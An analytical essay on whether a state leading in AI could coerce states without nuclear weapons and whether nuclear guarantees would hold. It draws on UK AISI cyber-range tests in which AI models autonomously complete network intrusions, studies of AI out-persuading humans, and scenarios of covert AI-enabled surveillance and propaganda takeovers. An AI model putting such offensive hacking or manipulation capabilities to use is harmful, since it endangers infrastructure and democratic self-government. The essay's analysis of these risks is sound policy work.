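# Coercion of states without nuclear weapons, and whether nuclear guarantees would hold, if one state led in AI

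## Nuclear guarantees, states without nuclear weapons, and what an AI lead is

Nine states own nuclear weapons. If one state gained a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI), its nuclear-armed rivals could still threaten to retaliate with those weapons, which might stop it from attacking or dictating to them. The other 188 states cannot make that threat themselves. Some, like Japan and Poland, rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but most have no such protector. This raises two questions: how far the leading state could dominate countries without nuclear weapons, and whether countries protected by a nuclear-armed ally could still count on that ally once it had fallen behind in AI.

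The imbalance between states with and without nuclear weapons already matters in wartime. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) lists the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, the United States and Iran, and Israel and both Palestine and Lebanon. In each, only one side has nuclear weapons. An AI lead would add another imbalance.

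### Deterrence, compellence and guarantees

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it or make it fail. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gave the example of Russia deterring the United States in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit whose podcast covers AI risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States can push Russia only so far on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russian leaders can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

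Compellence means using threats to make a state do something or stop doing something. In October 1962, for example, the United States put a naval blockade around Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Domination is largely compellence, because an AI leader that wants a neighbour's ports or data has to get the neighbour to hand them over. The main purpose of a nuclear guarantee, however, is to prevent an attack. A guarantee could prevent attacks and still be of little help against demands that stop short of one.

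Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Britain always has at least one submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles, so an attacker who destroyed every British base would still face nuclear retaliation.

Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally rather than on oneself. The United States keeps troops in South Korea partly to convince North Korea that invading the South would mean fighting Americans. A nuclear guarantee, or nuclear umbrella, is an explicit or implied promise that the protector's nuclear weapons also cover the ally. The United States gives South Korea this guarantee too. A patron is a nuclear-armed state that promises to defend another state. A lagging patron has fallen behind in AI but can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

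### Who has a guarantee

The nine states with nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. Russia had perhaps 4,400 of them, and Russia and the United States together had 83 per cent, which implies roughly 3,700 for the United States. China had about 620, France 290, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The British government no longer publishes the size of its stockpile, but in 2021 it raised the stockpile's ceiling from 225 to 260.

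For all other states, the most complete recent count comes from Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). The organisation, which favours the treaty banning nuclear weapons, sorts all 197 states that could join the treaty by whether their defence depends on these weapons.

| Position | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Own nuclear weapons | The nine above | 9 |
| Guarantee through NATO | Every NATO member except the United States, Britain and France | 29 |
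| Guarantee from the United States alone | Australia, Japan, South Korea | 3 |
| Guarantee from Russia | Belarus | 1 |
| No guarantee | All others | 155 |

The publisher's politics do not seem to have biased the numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a separate body, expected 32 countries to be under American extended deterrence once Sweden joined NATO (SIPRI 2023), and the NATO and bilateral rows also add up to 32. The Russian row is less settled. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*, an earlier edition from the same project, put Armenia under Russia's umbrella alongside Belarus. Whether a guarantee exists is sometimes a matter of judgement, especially where nobody has tested it.

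The table does not show the looser ties that some states have to a nuclear power. Ukraine is among the 155, although nuclear-armed states have supplied it with weapons against Russia. Taiwan does not appear because the count covers only UN members and a few other states able to join UN treaties. The United States arms Taiwan but does not say whether it would fight for it, a practice called strategic ambiguity. The Philippines has a mutual defence treaty with the United States but is among the 155 because it has also joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Other states, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, have no promise of defence from any nuclear power.

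A state can have a nuclear guarantee without trusting it. Norwegian People's Aid found that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons increased in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea during 2025 and early 2026, and attributed this to fear of Russia and China and a sense that American commitments were weakening. All four countries have a guarantee from the United States, which led in AI at the time. Allies can evidently lose confidence in a patron for reasons unrelated to its technology, so it will be hard to tell how much of any future loss of confidence is due to AI.

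### How large the AI lead is

An AI lead is a gap in AI capability large enough to let one state, the AI leader, do something militarily, economically or in cyberspace that its rivals cannot do or cannot stop. An example is the ability to shut down a neighbour's power grid at will. Scoring higher on a test of AI capability does not by itself give a state an AI lead.

Public measures of an AI lead show only how long one group of models takes to match another. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the scale came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

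For 2026 the nearest substitute is a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' own systems. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. This is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for the Chinese gap, because Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models but also keep some of their models closed. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

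The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar range for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers gave them 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and had them attack simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

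In April 2026, however, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and the institute does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. A later test gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Decoder describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

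Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), by contrast describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. This conflicts with the other figures less than it seems to, because a small difference in test scores can still take half a year to make up. On Epoch's scale, a lag of seven months also comes to only about 5 per cent of the score.

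The American lead over China in late 2026 is probably between four and seven months, and perhaps more in the hardest kinds of hacking. **That is far smaller than the lead assumed in the argument.** These figures describe released models, and reveal little about what the laboratories hold back, how many copies of a model each country can run, or how well its army uses them.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that a lead of months could become much bigger, a position it calls the dominance doctrine. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, better systems produce still better ones, and progress speeds up. On this view, the state that gets there first, even by a little, pulls further ahead every month, and its rivals never catch up. Faster progress also means that the same lag in months is a larger gap in capability.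 At 14 points a year, a lag of seven months is about 8 points, and at twice that rate it would be 16.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) set a stricter condition in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the first state to build a vastly superhuman AI gains a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumps very quickly. If it rises gradually, other states build their own systems and keep up. They add that with less extreme forms of AI, the advantage may go to whichever state spreads the technology through its economy, which need not be the state with the best model. Measurements so far do not settle which of these conditions will hold. The gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, which is not what runaway growth would look like, but under the dominance doctrine, the runaway phase comes after AI research has become largely automatic.

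### The assumption that nobody can disarm a nuclear rival

Both problems arise only if the AI leader cannot disarm its nuclear rivals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways it might try. It could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons in one blow, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks through which leaders send launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. Near-success would be useless, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would have to find every submarine and every truck-mounted missile at the same moment. Rivals would also work to protect their weapons. Kristensen and Korda think the wish to keep a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason why all nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals.

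Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to overcome these obstacles. Amadori and colleagues collect several means of doing so from the proponents' writings, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate and factories that produce missile interceptors by the thousand. Katzke and Futerman agree that a decisive advantage would require capabilities of this kind.

If the state leading in AI could prevent a nuclear patron from retaliating even for an attack on itself, the patron could not protect its allies by threatening retaliation. Japan, which has an American nuclear guarantee, would then be in the same position as Indonesia, which has none. Whether either country was coerced would depend on the leading state's intentions.

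The assumption might also hold for some nuclear-armed states and fail for others. It is most likely to hold for Russia and the United States, which spread thousands of warheads over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Britain is the most doubtful case, because outside a crisis it may have only one submarine at sea and no other way to retaliate.

### Three arrangements of leader and patron

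The scenario that would affect the most American allies is one in which China leads in AI and the United States lags. Japan, South Korea and Australia would be the most exposed, along with Taiwan, to which the American commitment is looser. Current figures put the United States ahead, but only by four to seven months. If it fell behind in AI, it would still have about six times as many usable warheads as China. Kristensen and Korda expect China's stockpile to stay much smaller than the American one, even though China may have at least as many intercontinental missiles by 2030.

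In the reverse case, the United States leads in AI and Russia is the patron that lags. This is the closest to the current situation. Russia's one remaining client is Belarus, where it appears to have deployed the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The case is useful mainly as a check on consistency, because anyone who believes Russia's promise to Belarus would hold against a far more advanced United States should also believe America's promise to Japan would hold if the United States were the one far behind, or be able to name the difference.

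The remaining arrangement has France and Britain protecting a Europe that is behind both the United States and China in AI. It would come about if Europeans could no longer rely on the American guarantee. France and Britain now have at most about 550 warheads between them, against Russia's 4,400, though France announced in March 2026 that it would build more. In AI, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scores 135 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 139 for an Alibaba model and 147 for an OpenAI model, both released the month before. Britain is harder to place because Epoch lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Britain's deterrent also depends on the American Trident missile programme. If the United States were the AI leader putting pressure on Europe, Britain would be relying on the United States to keep its missiles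 working.

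## The case that an AI leader could dominate states without nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the starkest version of this case in *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, an essay from January 2026. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as a human. If one country's military controlled them all and no other country had an equivalent, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn, similar to a war between humans and mice". Amodei presents this as a danger to plan for and says he is not claiming it is likely.

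Amodei argues that weaker states could defend themselves with drones and stronger computer security only if they had comparably powerful AI. Even if hacking favours neither attackers nor defenders in general, he expects the country with the best AI to win. His argument therefore depends on the size of the gap, which he does not quantify. A country seven months behind the leader is in a very different position from one with no comparable AI.

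*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a state's ability to project power widely and subdue adversaries whose nuclear deterrents still work. The weapons that could provide it include next-generation drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The paper compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Conquistadors owed their victory to thousands of indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic as well as to technology. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to produce such dominance, so a state might never gain that lead.

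Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that militaries without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even against nuclear-armed states. He also suggested that once an American victory was certain, the United States might offer China and other adversaries a deal, and that they would accept limits on their AI because they had no better option.

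All these writers say more about how an AI leader could overpower a state than about why that state's government would then obey. Suppose the AI leader wants a naval base on Indonesia's side of the Strait of Malacca, and the Indonesian government refuses. The AI leader could go to war, launch cyberattacks on Indonesia's infrastructure, cut off the country's access to AI, or manipulate its politicians and voters.

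### Conventional war

To get the base by war, the AI leader must turn better AI into better weapons, build them in large numbers and defeat Indonesia's armed forces. It must then either hold the coast it wants or frighten the government into leasing out that coast.

Amodei describes how AI could help with most of this. It could design drones that manoeuvre better, resist jamming and take less time to build. Better sensors would help the drones find their targets. Each drone would carry its own AI, and a more powerful system would coordinate millions or even billions of them. AI could also act as a "virtual Bismarck", advising on military strategy and diplomacy.

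Production is harder to speed up, because drones need factories, motors and batteries as well as software. Amodei concedes that the physical world may limit how fast AI workers can get things done. Aschenbrenner argued that robots would run the factories, but this assumes an industrial boom that has not yet happened. If the leader were only four to seven months ahead, its rivals might have equally good designs before its new factories opened.

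Victory in battle is still easy to believe, because the United States or China could already defeat the armed forces of most of the 155 states without a nuclear guarantee. Controlling a country afterwards is harder. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then stayed in Iraq for more than eight years. The drones Amodei fears would make occupation much easier if they could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Nobody has shown that they can, and he notes that most of the weapons now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

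Occupation is therefore the weakest part of this route. The leader could avoid most of it by seizing only a strip of coast, or by arming a local proxy to do the fighting. It would then have its base, but not an obedient Indonesian government.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

To coerce Indonesia through its computers, an attacker must break into the right networks, reach the machines that run power stations, ports or banks, and cause widespread damage that is slow to repair. Indonesia's government must also believe that giving in will stop the attacks.

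The evidence is strongest for the first step. AISI tests whether models can attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack. It finished an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the same model, which also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs a power station or a factory.

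Both networks were small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated defences against malicious software. The designers did not plant a way in. The models started with no login and had to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's Windows systems.

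AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
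|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

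Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking in. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That matters for poorer states, which have less to spend on defence.

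None of these tests involved damaging a country. Taking control of one company's Windows systems is very different from cutting off the power across Java and keeping it off. Of the three tests, Cooling Tower is the closest to such an attack, but it has only seven steps and no defenders.

Attacks on real governments have been disruptive but not coercive. Engadget reports that an AI-assisted hack took down some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that other AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government and the European Commission. Neither outlet reports that the attackers demanded anything. Britain's nuclear weapons did not prevent the attack on its department, which suggests that nuclear deterrence gives little protection against harm on this scale.

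The final step, getting the government to give in, is the most doubtful. Weaker states have often refused to yield to threats from stronger ones. To make a cyber threat believable, the attacker may also have to prove that it has access, which helps the defenders find and close the hole. The cost of the AISI runs suggests a way round this. If an attacker can find a new way in for a few hundred dollars, it loses little by revealing the old one. It could black out a city for a day, let engineers repair the damage, and then do it again by another method. If it could keep doing this, the threat would be much harder to dismiss.

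The advantage might not last long. Haigh expects that during 2027, models anyone can download will have the abilities shown on Zero Energy, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Indonesia could then use such models to find its own weaknesses first. Amodei would reply that the leader's newest models will have improved by then too. Whether the advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly Indonesia can repair the weaknesses it finds, and old equipment in a power station may take years to replace.

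### Dependence on the leader's chips, models and cloud services

The leader might not need to attack Indonesia if Indonesia relied on the leader's technology. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that chips could become the basis of economic power. AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, so a country's effective workforce would depend on how many chips it had and how good its models were. If Indonesia's tax office, hospitals and ports ran on AI agents in the leader's data centres, losing access would be like suddenly losing much of their workforce.

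This would make Indonesia obey only if it had come to depend on the supply and the leader's government could make its companies cut it off. It would also have to be true that no other supplier could replace it in time, and that losing it would hurt Indonesia more than leasing the base would.

Governments already control who gets advanced AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced caps on how many most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close allies and partners, but not Poland, which has an American nuclear guarantee. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The episode shows that a patron can restrict even an ally's access to AI, though the rule was meant to control where the chips went, not to extract a particular concession from Poland.

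Amodei wants to deny chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he thinks is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. Denying them too differs from compellence, because it is meant to keep a rival weak whatever the rival does, whereas a threat to cut off Indonesia's chips works only if Indonesia will keep getting them once it complies.

Access to the models themselves has so far been rationed mainly by companies, for safety reasons. Airbus Protect (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners working on defence. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The organisations these companies choose can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems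 before others can. Neither company was trying to coerce a state, but a government that controlled access could offer it in return for a concession.

The main weakness in this argument is its assumption that the leader controls supply. The best downloadable models, several of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by only a few months. If the United States cut Indonesia off, Indonesia could switch to a slightly older model and run it on chips it already had. Amodei points out that governments could also seize large data centres on their own territory, although this would not enable them to develop frontier models. A country that rented all its computing power from abroad would have neither option.

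Threats to withhold AI would be much stronger if the lead grew. Being a few months behind is an inconvenience for a hospital or a port, but a gap of several years could make a country's industries uncompetitive. But threatening one customer would give every other customer a reason to look for another supplier.

### Surveillance and persuasion

A subtler approach would be to change who governs Indonesia or what they want. The leader would read private communications, identify the people whose decisions matter, and find out which of them it could bribe, blackmail or persuade. It would also try to turn public opinion in favour of the base. The effects would have to last until the government decided and outweigh all the opposing influences.

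Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and make sense of all the messages it found. The Zero Energy results support this claim better than they support the claim that an AI could wreck a power grid. An intruder with administrative control of a network can often read what is stored on it, and copying a minister's emails is easier than causing lasting physical damage.

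The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other universities. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI models, human persuaders or a control chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

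AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

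The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control, while professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence.

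Most of the effect then faded. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring if the leader can choose its timing, because the effect of a campaign in the week before a referendum on the base would only need to last until the vote.

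The experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could change a government's policy. The participants were paid volunteers discussing British policies, not ministers deciding whether to accept a foreign base. Voters may be harder to move on national independence, especially if they suspect a foreign campaign. A shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement also does not equal 1.9 per cent of the vote. And since the experiments used commercial models, Indonesia's government could use AI to argue back.

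That last defence depends on who supplies the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies building persuasive systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. If most Indonesians got their information from the leader's chatbots, the leader could reach them every day without having to find people willing to talk for 14 minutes. Daily contact might also make up for the effects fading. The researchers did not test repeated conversations, so their results don't show whether the effects would build up.

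Surveillance has a different limitation. Amodei's fears are based on autocracies that watch their own citizens and can arrest the ones they dislike. A foreign state can read an Indonesian activist's messages, but it needs the Indonesian police to lock her up, so it must win over part of the Indonesian state before surveillance gives it much control over the rest.

### A takeover with no clear moment to respond

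Amodei considers the objection that a nuclear-armed country facing an army of drones could threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. He doubts that this would always work, partly because AI might help an attacker find submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He adds that even a working nuclear deterrent might be useless against a takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone, because there might never be a clear moment when everyone could see what was happening and a nuclear response would be appropriate.

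An invasion provides such a moment when troops cross the border. In the kind of takeover Amodei describes, a newspaper changes its editorial line, a minister resigns after a leak, and a party friendly to the AI leader wins a close election. Each event has an innocent explanation, and none would justify killing millions of people.

Having nuclear weapons would therefore make less difference to how exposed a state is. France could be as exposed to such a campaign as Indonesia, since it would be very unlikely to launch a nuclear missile over an election result. A nuclear guarantee would also make less difference. Japan relies on the United States to respond to an attack, but someone must first decide that an attack has taken place, and the Japanese government would be very unlikely to say so if the campaign had succeeded.

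The patron would also struggle to tell manipulation from an ally's honest change of mind. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have let American forces stay at their base in Subic Bay, and the forces left the following year. If an AI leader engineered a similar vote in Japan, it might look much the same from Washington. American nuclear weapons would be no help, because the government they protected would have asked the Americans to leave.

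The argument is weaker if the campaign has to be large and long. Persuasion that fades within months has to be constantly renewed, and every bribe, leak or friendly chatbot gives investigators another chance to trace the campaign. Discovery could turn the public against the base and the politicians who supported it. The leader would have the best chance with a closely contested decision that was hard to reverse, where a small effort at the right time would be enough.

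## The case that weak states can still refuse a much stronger one

Indonesia could expect to lose a war with the AI leader and still refuse to hand over the naval base. Weak states have often made that choice. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or 41 per cent, and threats from stronger states succeeded less often than threats from weaker ones.

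| Who made the threat | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A state that spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36% |
| A state that spent less than the target | 28 of 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear-armed state, against one without nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 | 18% |
| All threats without that nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 46% |

The six successes by nuclear-armed states were Soviet threats against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the threat against France could plausibly have involved the use of nuclear weapons.

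A critic on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva objected that these data make military weakness look like an asset. A more likely explanation is that the data leave out the easiest victories, because Sechser counts only explicit demands and so misses governments that do what a powerful neighbour wants before anyone threatens them. Strong states may also make harder demands. The figures therefore show that open threats by strong states usually fail, but not that Indonesia would be safer with a smaller army.

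Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* found much the same in 30 crises between the United States and far weaker states from 1950 to 2011. When the United States tried threats alone, it failed in 13 of 19 cases, a success rate of 32 per cent. Coercion worked better when it could include limited force such as air strikes, but targets still resisted about half the time. Haun's *On death ground* puts the success rate of coercion by great powers in general since the First World War at just over half.

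However, a stronger state may still get what it wants after a weaker one refuses. The United States achieved its main aims in 20 of Haun's 30 crises, sometimes by going to war after its threats had failed.

### Fear of the next demand

Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) models why a weak state might rationally refuse a stronger one. Giving in once can earn a state a reputation for giving in, which invites more demands. This is a particular worry when the challenger is strong, because it has the means to make further demands.

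Suppose the base is worth 10 to Indonesia, a war would do another 5 of damage, and the AI leader is certain to win. Indonesia would then lose 15 by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it should give in if the leader will never demand anything else.

Now suppose that if Indonesia gives in, there is an 80 per cent chance that the leader will return and take something else worth 10, such as control of a port. By giving in, Indonesia then loses 10 plus an expected 8, or 18. If Indonesia fights, the leader suffers losses too, and the chance of a second demand falls to 10 per cent. Indonesia then loses 15 plus an expected 1, or 16, so it is better off fighting even though it knows it will lose the war. With these numbers, it should refuse whenever it thinks the chance of another demand after giving in is above 60 per cent.

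The leader could solve this problem by compensating Indonesia with slightly more than 2, or by asking for a smaller base. Sechser argues that strong states often fail to do so because they underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation. Suppose the leader thinks Indonesia puts the chance of another demand at only 50 per cent. It will calculate that Indonesia would lose 15 by giving in and 16 by fighting, so it will offer no compensation. Indonesia will then refuse, to the leader's surprise.

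Sechser's own example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's attempt to coerce Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, several islands and a border further from Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

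Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland chose to fight and stayed independent. The comparison supports Finland's decision, although Finland also had more room to retreat and terrain that suited defenders.

*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* gives another reason why strength can make coercion less likely to succeed. In its model, the stronger state makes a single demand, and the target can accept it or fight a war in which the winner takes everything. Both sides suffer losses in the war, whoever wins. A state that expects to win easily has less to fear from a refusal, so it demands more and runs a greater risk of being refused. A state that led in AI might therefore fail more often than a weaker state would, because it would demand more.

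Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain refusals without relying on reputation. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in, so it might as well keep what it has for as long as it can. On this account, Indonesia would fight, even with no hope of deterring the leader, because it thought the demands would continue whether or not it gave in.

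### Demands that a government cannot survive

Haun thinks the current demand usually matters more than fear of future demands. A government will refuse to give up its homeland or its own power as long as it can still resist, because no punishment is much worse than what it would lose by complying.

Iraq's refusal in February 1991 illustrates this. On the eve of the American-led ground invasion, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet-brokered deal that gave his army 21 days to leave Kuwait, but President George H. W. Bush insisted on 48 hours. Meeting that deadline would have forced the army to abandon its heavy weapons, leaving Iraq's southern border exposed and Saddam more vulnerable to a revolt, so he chose to face the invasion. The Shia and Kurdish uprisings after the war suggest that his fear of revolt was reasonable.

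Haun also explains why strong states make demands that are so hard to accept. A state that could win a great deal through war will settle only for a large concession. The easier victory becomes, the more the strong state demands, until it asks for something the weak government can't survive giving up. In a rare exception, Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938 without a fight, but German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

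Haun and Sechser would therefore advise a state that led in AI differently. Haun would expect a modest demand to have a good chance of success. Indonesia's government, for example, could survive leasing out a strip of coast for a generous rent, but not handing over control of its army. Sechser would warn that even a modest demand can fail if it looks like the first of many.

Some evidence supports Sechser's argument. According to Cebul and colleagues, his later work found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had attacked them before or could send its forces far from home. Each of these traits makes further demands more likely. But the data can't show what the governments were thinking, and a nearby aggressor also threatens a government's survival.

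### Threats that are cheap to carry out

AI may let a state carry out its threats with little sacrifice. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that such threats are less persuasive. The United States can now use drones, contractors and allied troops, and borrow the money to pay for them, so its willingness to drop a few bombs reveals little about whether it would fight a long war. By her count, American threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

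Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts both Chamberlain's numbers and her reasoning. She has only 19 cases, and he rejects three of her Cold War successes, which lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent. He also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that takes almost no sacrifice to carry out. In his view, American force is "not cheap enough" because the United States can readily bear the burden of air strikes, but not of the long ground operations that would break a stubborn opponent. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi knew how far the United States would go.

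Visible preparation for war seems to help threats succeed. In Sechser's data, half of the threats accompanied by troop mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded, against one in eight of the others. A state leading in AI might try to get the same effect by blacking out Jakarta for a day. Yet if hacking is as cheap as AISI's tests suggest, a blackout would be little evidence that the state was willing to send an army. Chamberlain's argument applies to cheap attacks that have to be followed by expensive action, and would be much weaker if the cheap attacks did enough damage by themselves.

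### The nuclear monopoly, Vietnam and Afghanistan

The closest precedent for one state alone having a decisive technology is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. None of the six successful threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser's data comes from those years. The Soviet Union helped communist governments take power across Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the blockade continued for almost a year. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up.

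The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is an imperfect guide to an AI lead. The United States had few bombs, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe, while Indonesia has no such force. Dropping a bomb on a city would also have been far out of proportion to a dispute over road access to Berlin. An AI leader could do something much smaller, such as shutting down a single port, and threaten to do more. The failures of 1945–49 are therefore mostly evidence about weapons too destructive to use in a limited dispute.

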